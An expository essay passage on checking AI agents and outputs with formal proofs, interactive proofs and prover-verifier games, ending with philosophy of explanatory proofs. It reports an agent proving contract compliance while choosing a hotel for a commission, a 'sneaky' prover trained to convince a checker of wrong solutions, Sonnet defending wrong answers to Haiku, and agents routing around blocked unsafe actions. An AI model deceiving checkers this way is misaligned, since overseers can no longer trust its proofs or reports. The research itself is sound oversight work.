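4. The Airlock runs as its designers specified.

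None of these concerns the agent, so the parties can examine them once and then use any agent. They also need an argument that the recorded state matches the real world. The hotel ratings, for example, may come from a language model that both parties chose in advance. A proof can show that the recorded rating is at least 7, but not that the family will like the hotel.

Ciliberto and colleagues argue that their approach saves people from designing a detailed policy, because the parties state only what must remain true and the agent justifies each action. This is convincing for a budget but less so for the workshop robot, where the parties could not just write "no collision". The control step must preserve the contract from every state that obeys it, and a robot half a metre from someone and moving towards them at 3 metres per second hasn't collided yet but can no longer stop in time. The contract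 would have to include the stopping condition, so someone would still have to work out the invariant.

The theorem has a machine-checked proof in Lean, but Ciliberto and colleagues report no experiments with agents. They say such experiments should measure, among other things, whether agents find proofs in time and complete useful work at an acceptable cost. They add that the experiments must count successful tasks as well as violations, since a system could avoid all violations by rejecting every action. How readily current models can produce the required proofs depends partly on how developers train them.

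### Proving a permission policy

Many organisations already control agents with a permission policy, which lists the files, websites and services that an agent may use. Enforcing the policy is simple, but reviewing changes to it is harder. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026), a report from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses Z3 to review these changes for agents that run for long periods and need new permissions as they work. The approach follows earlier proofs about access policies at Amazon Web Services.

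To check whether a policy stays within a boundary, Z3 can look for an action that the policy allows and the boundary forbids. If such an action exists, Z3 returns it as a counterexample, and if none exists, the policy is within the boundary. According to the product page for NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the software that runs the agents, its policy prover likewise either establishes that the modelled permissions stay within the operator's boundary or identifies a concrete action that exceeds it. A reviewer can understand such an action without reading any formulas.

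Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a similar tool and gives an example of a mistake it can catch. A rule allows ports 80 and 443, two channels for network traffic, on production systems. If an agent shortens it to "production and port 80, or port 443", the new rule also allows port 443 on systems that aren't in production. A few tests could easily miss this, but an attempt to prove the two rules equivalent would fail.

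Such comparisons are reliable only if the policy language is simple enough that a program can always decide them. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives this as one reason NVIDIA adopted Cedar. Contracts can express more kinds of constraints because the Airlock only has to check a proof, but no general procedure can decide every statement an agent might have to prove.

A proof about a policy covers every action the policy permits, before the agent proposes any of them. It doesn't show that the software enforces the policy correctly, or that the policy's limits are sensible.

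### Safe steps and finished tasks

Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for language-model agents. It finds that checks during operation are the most mature way to enforce safety, but the guarantees cover only single actions or short sequences. In one study of household agents, such checks reduced unsafe actions by 65%.

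Another study tested agents on customer transactions. The checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes to their goals. This is consistent with the theorems above, which guarantee only the constraints someone has written down, but it suggests that the share of blocked actions is a poor measure of success. The result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty.

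### What is allowed and why the agent chose it

These checks can explain a blocked action quite well. For example, the robot is not allowed to drive at 1.0 metres per second because it would need 0.6 metres to stop and has 0.5. A technician can use this rule and these numbers to predict that 0.9 would pass. In Koomullil's test, the log entry for every blocked action contained the failed condition, the value that broke it and the value it required. Wu and colleagues' system can likewise trace an "unsatisfiable" verdict to the rules that caused it.

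A rejected proof in the Airlock explains less. The action may break the contract, or it may obey the contract and the agent may have written a bad proof. Showing that the action would have broken the contract requires a counterexample or a proof of the violation.

A shield, like the output layer that caps the speed, can make an explanation true. If the network proposes 1.0 and the shield brakes instead, the robot brakes because of the stopping rule. A record of the proposal and the substitution is good evidence for this.

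If the network proposes a speed of 0.9 and the shield allows it, the check shows only that 0.9 is within the rule. A speed of 0.3 would also have passed. The network might have chosen 0.9 because it had learned to keep a safe distance, or because it had learned to go as fast as possible and slightly misjudged the limit. The shield allows 0.9 in either case, but the two networks may behave very differently if someone removes the shield or changes the rule.

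Koomullil's log includes the text in which the agent proposed each blocked action, but the check doesn't test whether that text gives the agent's real reason. Ciliberto and colleagues state that the Airlock doesn't identify an agent's motives. In their example, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating, and the hotel then receives a rating of 5. If the rating had been 8, the agent could have proved that the booking was within the contract and still made it for the commission.

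The family could add a clause requiring that no other suitable hotel be cheaper. The agent would then have to prove that it had found the lowest price, and its motives would matter less to the family. But if several hotels cost the same, it could still choose the one that pays the commission, and the proof would look the same.

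## Training a model to prove its answers

An agent can use the Airlock only if it can write the required proofs. A model can learn to write proofs, at least for questions that already have a checker. Such a proof covers only one answer, like the certificate for a single graph.

### Proofs by question and answer

The checkers described so far read a finished proof. In an *interactive proof*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, the checker also asks the prover questions and picks some of them at random. The prover may have unlimited computing power, but the checker has to be fast.

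In a well-known example, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims they are different colours. The man puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she can always answer correctly. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

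A weak checker can verify much more if it can ask the prover questions. With a single message, the prover can prove claims that have short certificates, such as that a 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. With many rounds of questions, it can prove the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take extremely long. Two provers who can't communicate, like suspects in separate rooms, can prove even more. According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), a fast checker can use them to verify exponentially long computations, because it seems hard for them to cheat consistently.

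### Self-Proving models

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to trained models. Let F(x) be the correct answer to a question x. A person designs a checker V for this kind of question and proves that it is complete and sound in the following sense:

- Completeness: there is an honest prover that always convinces V of F(x), for every x.
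- Soundness: for every prover P, every x and every wrong answer y, Pr[V accepts y after questioning P] ≤ s, where s is a small number.

The trained model appears in neither property. Its own score is its *verifiability*, an average over questions drawn from some distribution μ:

ver = Pr[V accepts the model's answer y to x], with x drawn from μ

A model is β-Self-Proving if this probability is at least β. Its answers are then right with probability at least β − s.

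Soundness holds for every question, however badly the model is trained. The checker rejects a badly trained model's answers more often, but it still accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. A benchmark score doesn't provide this guarantee, because a model that is right 99% of the time may be wrong about the question a user has just asked.

### Proving a greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. Suppose the numbers are 12 and 18, and the model answers 6. Its proof consists of the numbers −1 and 1, because

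(−1) × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6

The checker confirms this sum and confirms that 6 divides both 12 and 18. Any number that divides both also divides their difference, 18 − 12 = 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

No wrong answer can pass, so the soundness error s is zero. For example, 3 divides both 12 and 18, but no pair of numbers would prove it because adding multiples of 12 and 18 always gives a multiple of 6. The answer 12 equals 1 × 12 + 0 × 18, but it fails because it doesn't divide 18. A suitable pair always exists for the right answer, and the checker needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

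The model was a transformer with 6.3 million parameters. *Transcript learning* trains it on correct answers with proofs that the checker accepts. *Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* has the model write its own proofs and reinforces those that pass. This works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. *Annotated transcript learning* adds to each example some intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor.

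| Training | Right answer | Right answer with valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the model could give far more correct answers than it could prove. The verifier's acceptance established that an answer was right, but its rejection was very weak evidence of an error, because about 97% of the answers without a valid proof were right. Training with verifier feedback helped but took more than a month on one graphics processor, compared with about 75 minutes for each run with annotations. The models trained with annotations also proved answers that need more steps of Euclid's algorithm than their examples showed, so they had not merely learned to write out the steps.

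Amit and colleagues use finding common divisors only as a demonstration, since the task doesn't require a neural network. Their method also needs a separate checker and a separately trained model for each kind of question. They point out that training with feedback from a checker has since become common for large language models, under the name "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards". In much of this training, the checker only compares the final answer with a stored correct one. This can make a model more accurate, but it doesn't give a user with a new question a proof to check. Models that write Lean or Rocq proofs are closer to the original idea, because a proof assistant can also check proofs of new statements.

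The proof that 6 is the greatest common divisor also explains why. Anyone who knows that a common divisor of two numbers divides their difference can see that no common divisor is larger than 6, and can apply the same reasoning to other pairs.

But the proof doesn't explain how the model found the answer. Amit and colleagues report that models proved slightly more answers when the numbers were written in a base with several prime factors, such as 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7. In base 210, the last digit alone determines whether a number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The model may therefore rely partly on patterns in the digits, which don't appear in the proof.

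### Training the checker as well

For many questions, nobody knows how to write a checker. One option is to train a second network as the checker. In a *prover–verifier game*, which Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, training rewards the checker for correct verdicts and the prover for convincing the checker. The hope is that the only stable outcome is a sound way of proving things.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that this hope can fail. In the original game, the prover sends one message. Unless the players' strategies are severely restricted, a stable outcome of this game may not be a valid proof system, and a valid proof system may not be a stable outcome. They propose games with more rounds or more provers. They also warn that a checker with a low average error may still have a weakness that a prover can exploit every time.

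*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. A model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller model, the checker, estimated whether they were right. A prompt assigned the prover either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the checker, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. Each round of training first improved the checker, using solutions from earlier rounds and the known answers, and then trained the prover against it.

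The researchers also asked people to judge solutions under time pressure. People judged the helpful solutions more accurately as training went on, although the training had used no human judgements. By contrast, training a model only to get the right answer had made its solutions harder to check. The improvement came with lower accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the model solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% after training for correctness alone.

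People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions. The same network plays both roles, so the training that made its helpful solutions clearer also made it better at misleading people. Anyone who uses such a model relies on it staying in the helpful role.

Kim and Lee avoid this loss of accuracy by first training a solver only to be right, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a checker can follow them. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, and it loses reward if it makes a wrong answer convincing. With small, older models, the solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

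Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the same answer. This is much weaker than requiring it to match what the system computes, because the translator may supply a neat argument for an answer the solver reached another way. Kirchner and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. Legibility lets people verify a solution whatever reasoning produced it, and they consider this more important than understanding the model when the stakes are high.

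### What a trained checker loses

The checker for common divisors is sound against every possible prover. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers of the same kind as the helpful one, and in practice they test a limited set of attacks. A trained checker that has resisted these attacks may still fail against a new one.

A checker's average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared language models' verdicts on proofs with those of a mechanical checker. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts matched the mechanical checker's on 91% of its own proofs and 89% of those by OpenAI's o3. o3's verdicts matched on 81% of its own proofs and 92% of Gemini's. Newer models may well do better, but if a checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in ten, a prover that can try 20 different bad proofs has roughly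 an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Repeating the check may not help either, because a trained checker that has overlooked an error once will probably overlook it again. In the colour-blind man's test, each round halves the chance of deception because he tosses a new coin each time.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) tested a trained checker in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They instructed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged it. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers. It accepted 18 when they also told Sonnet that its opponent was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, though this difference could be due to chance.

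In another test, Sonnet simply tried to answer the questions. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct initial answers without a revision and 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder questions of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, these figures were 25% and 32%, so Haiku's acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

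### Conviction without explanation

The colour-blind man ends up convinced that the balls have different colours, but he doesn't learn which is red or what the difference looks like. He knows the right answer before his friend gives it, because he tossed the coin. He could have written the whole conversation himself, so he learns nothing more from it, and a transcript wouldn't convince anyone else.

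A proof with this property is a *zero-knowledge proof*. More precisely, whenever the claim is true, a fast program can produce, without the prover's help, conversations that are practically indistinguishable from real ones. The full definition requires this even if the checker breaks the rules to extract information. The man could do so by secretly bringing in a third ball, so his simple version is zero-knowledge only if he follows the rules.

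Zero-knowledge proofs are useful when the prover wants to keep something secret. For example, a company might want to prove a fact about its model without revealing the weights. These proofs also show that a proof can convince without explaining, since the recipient can be as certain as they like that the claim is true and still have no idea why.

This separation is guaranteed only for claims that the checker couldn't settle alone, because "knowledge" here means what the checker could compute. The proof about 12 and 18 is technically zero-knowledge, since the checker could quickly find −1 and 1 itself, but it is still a good explanation. If the checker couldn't settle a claim alone, a zero-knowledge proof of it can't contain a reason that the checker could verify. Otherwise, the program that imitates the conversation would also produce such a reason, and the checker could have used that program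 to settle the claim.

### When a person does the checking

Interactive proofs assume that the checker makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to human checkers, who sometimes make them. They aim for "verifiability without transparency", in which a person decides whether to accept an answer without seeing inside the model.

The main example tests a language model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. For each check, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails.

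Let q be an upper limit on the probability that a bad schedule passes a check that the organiser carries out correctly, and c a lower limit on the probability that the organiser does so. A bad schedule then passes each check with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser accepts the schedule once the product of these limits over all the checks falls to a chosen level δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of accepting a bad schedule is then at most δ, whatever answers the model gives and however it adapts them. A good schedule passes n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ, where a is a lower limit on the probability that the model gives an adequate answer. Adding checks therefore protects better against bad schedules but makes it more likely that a mistake will cause the organiser to reject a good one.

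These limits can be hard to meet. Suppose there are 100 requirements, the organiser gets 90% of checks right, and δ is 5%. A schedule with one conflict passes each random check with probability up to 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991, so the organiser needs 332 checks. The guaranteed chance that a good schedule passes them all is practically zero. Checking the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss a conflict at most 1% of the time, if the second check is as reliable as the first. Random checks are much more useful when each one is likely to expose an error.

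Checking the product of two matrices, or tables of numbers, is such a case when the matrices are large. A person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results, which takes much less arithmetic than redoing the multiplication. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with redoing the whole multiplication, for the same total effort. They aim to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of right ones.

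| Method | Wrong products accepted, at most | Right products accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five checks meet both targets, but the figures depend on assumptions about how mentally demanding each task is. Redoing the multiplication would also meet both targets if it were half as demanding as assumed. Zhang and colleagues did not test any of this on people. They also exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input, such as the claim that the robot always obeys its speed limit, which a controller might break only at distances that random checks miss.

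### Proving how well a model performs

A claim about average performance suits random checks better, because a substantial exaggeration requires many false results. Suppose a company says its model answers 90% of questions correctly, and an auditor wants to confirm this to within one percentage point (g = 0.01). Without help, the auditor has to evaluate roughly 1/g² = 10,000 answers, and each may need an expert. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows that with the company's help the auditor needs only about 1/g = 100 evaluations, apart from a constant factor.

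In the simplest version, the auditor collects 10,000 new questions, the company evaluates all the model's answers and reports the results, and the auditor re-evaluates a random sample. To raise the average by one percentage point, the company must falsify at least 1% of the results. At that rate, the auditor has a 63% chance of finding at least one false result in 100 random checks, and a 95% chance in 300.

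The auditor still has to collect about 10,000 questions, and Couteau and colleagues prove that in general no protocol can avoid this. An auditor who generates questions with a program that both sides can run needs far fewer, but the result then describes the model's performance on artificial questions.

Honest evaluators may also disagree, especially about whether an answer is safe or culturally appropriate. The method still works if the margin is more than twice the average disagreement. For example, if the company's and the auditor's evaluators give opposite verdicts on 2% of answers, the auditor needs a margin of more than four percentage points to confirm the claim. Couteau and colleagues apply the method to accuracy, fairness between groups, harmlessness and several other measures.

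Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, study the related problem of checking that a learner has found nearly the best rule of a given type. If the rules depend on only k inputs, the checker needs a number of examples proportional to 2ᵏ, regardless of the total number of inputs.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) further reduces the work of checking by using two competing provers, at least one of them honest. In its example, a researcher is choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact, and testing one prediction may require making the proteins and imaging them in a laboratory. The researcher picks random cases and asks both provers for the models' predictions and the true results. If the provers disagree about any value, the researcher checks that value to find out which prover lied, then relies on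 the other's reports. A single experiment is therefore enough to choose a model whose error rate is within a small margin of the better one's.

Canetti and colleagues also give a protocol for cases where both models are so accurate that any fixed margin would be too coarse. It guarantees that the chosen model's error rate exceeds the better model's by at most a small fraction of that rate, such as 1% of it. The researcher still needs only one experiment, but the provers' work can grow exponentially with the size of the inputs. They show that no general method is likely to avoid this growth.

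## When a proof explains and when it only establishes

The prover in a zero-knowledge proof withholds the reason on purpose. The writer of an ordinary mathematical proof hides nothing, yet readers who have followed every step sometimes complain that they still don't know why the theorem is true. Philosophers who study this complaint often use a small example, the formula for adding up the first n whole numbers:

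1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

For n = 100, this gives 100 × 101/2 = 5,050.

### Two proofs of one formula

One proof uses *mathematical induction*. The formula holds for n = 1, because 1 × 2/2 = 1. Now suppose that it holds for some number k. Adding the next number to the sum gives

k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2

which is the formula for k + 1. So the formula holds for 1, therefore for 2, therefore for 3, and so on for every whole number.

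The other proof writes the sum twice, forwards and backwards:

1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) + n

n + (n − 1) + … + 2 + 1

Each number in the upper row and the number below it add up to n + 1. There are n pairs, so the two rows total n(n + 1), and each row totals half of that.

Both proofs are short, elementary and valid, but many people find only the second explanatory. Lange (2009), in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, collects earlier writers' verdicts. Gila Hanna, who distinguishes proofs that prove from proofs that explain, called the induction an acceptable proof that does not show why the sum is n(n + 1)/2. Students in a few psychological studies made similar complaints about inductive proofs. But James Robert Brown thought that induction explains more than a picture of the pairing would, because the step from n to n + 1 best characterises the whole numbers.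 Lange points out that neither side offered much argument.

Hanna's interest in the distinction comes from teaching. *Challenges to the Importance of Proof* argues that proof in the classroom is mainly meant to promote understanding, so a teacher with two valid proofs has a reason to choose the pairing. Teachers can look for proofs that promote understanding, but a theory also has to identify the feature that the pairing has and the induction lacks.

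### Steiner: what the result depends on

Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof uses a *characterising property*, one that singles out an object in the theorem from others of its kind. The proof makes it evident that the result depends on this property. If we put a different object into the proof, we should be able to see "how the theorem changes in response".

The pairing passes this test. It relies on a symmetry of the sequence 1, 2, …, n, in which any two numbers at equal distances from the two ends add up to n + 1. For the odd numbers 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1), each pair adds up to 2n instead. There are again n pairs, so the sum is n × 2n/2 = n². The induction does not help us find this new sum. Steiner (1999) remarked in *Sum of the first n positive integers* that one usually has to discover a theorem before one can prove it by induction.

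Steiner also applied the idea to Pythagoras' theorem. A line drawn from the right angle, perpendicular to the longest side, cuts the triangle into two smaller ones of the same shape as the original. The areas of the small triangles add up to the area of the large one. Since all three have the same shape, the squares on their longest sides add up in the same way, and those sides are the three sides of the original triangle. If we widen or narrow the right angle, the small triangles no longer fill the large one exactly, and calculating the difference leads to the law of cosines, which holds for all triangles. Steiner concluded that most of the usual proofs of the theorem don't explain it, because they can't be varied like this.

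Gijsbers (2017), in *A Quasi-Interventionist Theory of Mathematical Explanation*, objects that the definition is vague about which objects are "of the same kind", and too strict, since many other sequences have the symmetry that the pairing uses. Gijsbers therefore drops the characterising property and keeps the idea of variation. An explanation becomes a *proof recipe*, which proves the theorem and shows the reader what the result would be for other inputs. In the pairing proof, the recipe is that if n numbers pair up so that each pair totals C, their sum is nC/2.

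The induction also contains a recipe, which proves any formula that is right for the first term and grows by the correct amount at each step. But someone has to guess the formula before the recipe can test it, whereas the pairing produces the formula.

The recipe isn't written in the proof, and a reader has to grasp it. Gijsbers suggests checking whether people who claim to understand the pairing have any idea how to add up the odd numbers. If they don't, they haven't understood the pairing.

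### Kitcher: fewer patterns of argument

Philip Kitcher held that whether a proof explains its theorem depends on the whole body of accepted arguments, not on the proof alone. On his view, science and mathematics explain things by deriving as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. A proof explains its theorem if its pattern belongs to the collection of patterns that does this best.

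It is unclear which proof of the sum is more explanatory on this account. Induction is a single pattern that proves a vast number of theorems about whole numbers, while pairing works only for sums with the right symmetry, so the inductive proof seems to unify more. Kitcher had written in 1975 that inductive proofs explain. But he also required patterns to be restrictive, because otherwise "accept whatever you like" would unify everything. One could argue that induction is too loose a pattern to count for much, since most of each proof is algebra that differs from one theorem to the next. The answer then depends on how one counts patterns, and Gijsbers thinks the theory has severe technical problems of this general sort.

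### Lange: circles and striking features

Lange tries to settle the matter with a single assumption, that explanations in mathematics cannot run in a circle. If the induction explains the formula, then the case n = 1 helps to explain all the other cases, including n = 5. But one can equally well start at 5, where 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 = 5 × 6/2. The step upwards is the same as before. For the step downwards, taking k away from the sum of the first k numbers leaves

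k(k + 1)/2 − k = (k − 1)k/2

which is the formula for k − 1. According to Lange, the two proofs differ only in where they start, so if one explains, both do. Then the case n = 1 would help to explain the case n = 5 and the other way round, which is a circle. Lange concludes that neither proof explains.

Several philosophers reject this argument. Alan Baker, in *Mathematical Induction and Explanation*, denies that the two proofs must be equally explanatory. One difference is that the usual proof starts at the first number and needs a step in only one direction. Dougherty (2017), in *What inductive explanations could not be*, argues nearly the opposite, that the two inductions present the same explanation, so there is no circularity to avoid. Hoeltje, Schnieder and Steinberg (2013), in *Explanation by induction*, also rebut the argument and defend a qualified view that inductive proofs can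 explain. Lange concedes that the argument won't persuade anyone who believes 1 is somehow more basic than the other numbers.

A footnote in Lange's paper may be more useful than the main argument. The step from k to its neighbours could explain why the formula holds for all whole numbers or for none, because it shows that the formula can't hold for one number and fail for the next. The induction may therefore explain why there are no exceptions, and the pairing may explain why the formula is n(n + 1)/2, which would account for much of the disagreement.

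Lange's later theory also starts from what people want to know. In *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs* (2016), he holds that a proof explains a result if it uses a feature of the problem of the same kind as the one that strikes us in the result. If nothing about a result is striking, there is no difference between explaining it and merely proving it.

For example, someone picks a number p at random between 0 and 1 and makes a coin that lands heads with probability p. In 2,000 tosses, every number of heads from 0 to 2,000 is equally likely, with probability 1/2001. One proof is a page of calculus in which nearly everything happens to cancel. The other replaces each toss with another random number between 0 and 1, which counts as heads if it is less than p. Counting p, there are now 2,001 random numbers from the same source, and the number of heads is how many of them are below p. Since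 p is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, or any other, every number of heads is equally likely. The result is striking because it is symmetric between outcomes, and the second proof derives that symmetry from the symmetry between the random numbers.

Another example uses the digits 1 to 9 on a calculator keypad. Taking the three digits of any row, column or diagonal forwards and then backwards gives a number such as 123321 or 951159. There are 16 of these numbers, and all are divisible by 37. Dividing each one by 37 proves this but makes it look like a coincidence. A second proof uses the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they have the form a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then 1221 × (91a + 10d), and 1221 is 33 × 37. The result is striking because all 16 numbers share a property, and this proof derives that property from another one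 they share. Checking the 16 cases separately resembles the table of 5,001 speeds for the workshop robot.

This theory probably favours the pairing proof of the sum formula. The formula is striking because it reduces a long addition to one multiplication, and the pairing turns the addition into n equal amounts, which the induction never does. But a reader struck by the formula's lack of exceptions might judge differently.

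### Is explanation a matter of taste?

Such disagreements encourage sceptics. Michael Resnik and David Kushner doubted in 1987 that any proof explains, if explaining means more than giving people information relevant to their interests at the time. They added that mathematicians rarely describe themselves as explaining. Lange answers this by citing detailed case studies by Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu, which show mathematicians distinguishing proofs that explain from proofs that only establish a result. This is good evidence that the distinction matters to mathematicians, but it doesn't prove that the distinction lies in the proofs themselves.

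Intellectual Mathematics' *Critique of Lange's theory of explanation* accepts that brute-force calculations fail to explain, but holds that the difference between proofs that explain and proofs that don't is how well a mind can grasp them. Gijsbers also allows a subjective element, because mathematics alone doesn't determine which of two linked facts explains the other. He argues that some good explanations of physical events have a subjective element too.

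As the sceptics say, whether a proof explains depends on who reads it and what they want to know, but that doesn't make it a matter of taste. Whether a particular reader of the pairing can then add up the odd numbers is a fact we can check by asking them to do it.

### Proofs that no one can read through

All these accounts assume that someone reads the proof. Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem made that assumption doubtful. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a competent person can read it from beginning to end and understand it. Nobody can do this with the part of Appel and Haken's proof that was carried out by computer. Tymoczko concluded that our knowledge of the theorem rests partly on an experiment, and that accepting it as proved changes what "proof" means.

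Tymoczko imagined a community on Mars with a mathematical genius called Simon. Others can check Simon's early proofs. Later, he skips the difficult steps and vouches for them, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko saw no difference in form between this and an appeal to a computer. We have better grounds for trusting the computer, but they come from experience with machines, not from mathematics.

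Paul Teller replied that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable is not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, a new method of checking would not change the concept of proof. Secco and Pereira (2017) examine how the dispute drew on Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, and argue that some of the supposed problems disappear when we look at the distinction differently.

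Teller's reply is convincing about whether the theorem is true, especially since Gonthier had the whole argument checked in Coq. But surveying a proof lets readers see what the result depends on as well as catch errors, and better checking does not restore that understanding.

### Programs whose proofs nobody reads

The computer scientist Richard Lipton was at Yale when Haken lectured there on the proof. In *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), Lipton still describes the proof as not checkable by a human. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis turned a similar worry into an attack on the whole idea of proving programs correct, arguing that such proofs could never increase anyone's confidence in software.

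De Millo and colleagues start from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. They regard a proof as a message. Its author explains it to colleagues at a blackboard, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it and connect it with other fields. After enough of this, the community treats the theorem as established. In their view, a proof that has not been through this process gives little reason to believe the theorem. They give the example of an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results, both based on long calculations. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group went back to reconsider its result only after a third group had confirmed the American one in a different way.

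A proof about a program goes through no such process, because it is long, shallow and dull, and nobody would be eager to show it to a friend. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer could only believe it blindly or not at all. They also thought that real programs are so imperfect that the message would always be "NOT VERIFIED", and that programs change constantly, so verification would have to begin again each time.

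Leslie Lamport answered them in a *Letter to the Editor*. He granted that they had made some excellent observations, but thought they had set up a false choice between sensible engineering with no verification and an unrealistic programme that only its most naive supporters defended.

The forecast turned out to be wrong. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries typically run to 600,000 lines, thirty times the length of the imaginary proof, and a checker accepts them. The message "NOT VERIFIED" has also been useful, because it has exposed hundreds of bugs. When a program changes, a machine can redo the tedious work.

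Belief in such a proof need not be blind either, because many people use the same checker on many proofs, attack it, find bugs such as the one in Lean, and repair them. This is the social process that De Millo and colleagues described, except that the community examines the checker and the specification instead of each proof. Their story about the topologists now supports the case for machine-checked proofs, since a proof checker could have located the mistake that neither group could find.

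Their argument holds up much better as a point about understanding. The social process exposes errors, and it also turns an argument into something that people can restate, generalise and use elsewhere. De Millo and colleagues treated these as one job. A machine can replace the reader in finding errors, but a checker can accept 600,000 lines without anyone gaining an understanding they could pass on. They also observed that a programmer who sees "VERIFIED" does not know within what limits the program will work, or what happens beyond them. That is still true, and an explanation would supply that kind of knowledge.

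### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medallists revived this dispute in a statement that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the statement appeared a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. The medallists object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight.

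The medallists' account of how a result becomes part of mathematics closely resembles the 1979 account by De Millo and colleagues. A solution used to be a sign of new ideas, which the community then studied through talks, discussions and simplifications until, ideally, a student could learn them from a textbook. But De Millo and colleagues thought that without this process nobody would have reason to believe a proof. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but fear that a flood of "true/false" statements will arrive without the understanding that used to come with them.

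More than 7,000 people signed the letter within a week, but Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum on which some mathematicians seek understanding mainly to solve problems and others solve problems mainly to understand, and he considers neither attitude the right one. He still agrees that people learn a great deal from working on a problem, whether or not they solve it. At about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but in the attempt he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers. He later understood that topic much better because he had found the pattern himself.

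In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that understanding is relative and always selective. He says mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood, so formally verified proofs by machines give them more to build on. M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding, but points out that universities and journals rewarded producing results long before AI became good at it.

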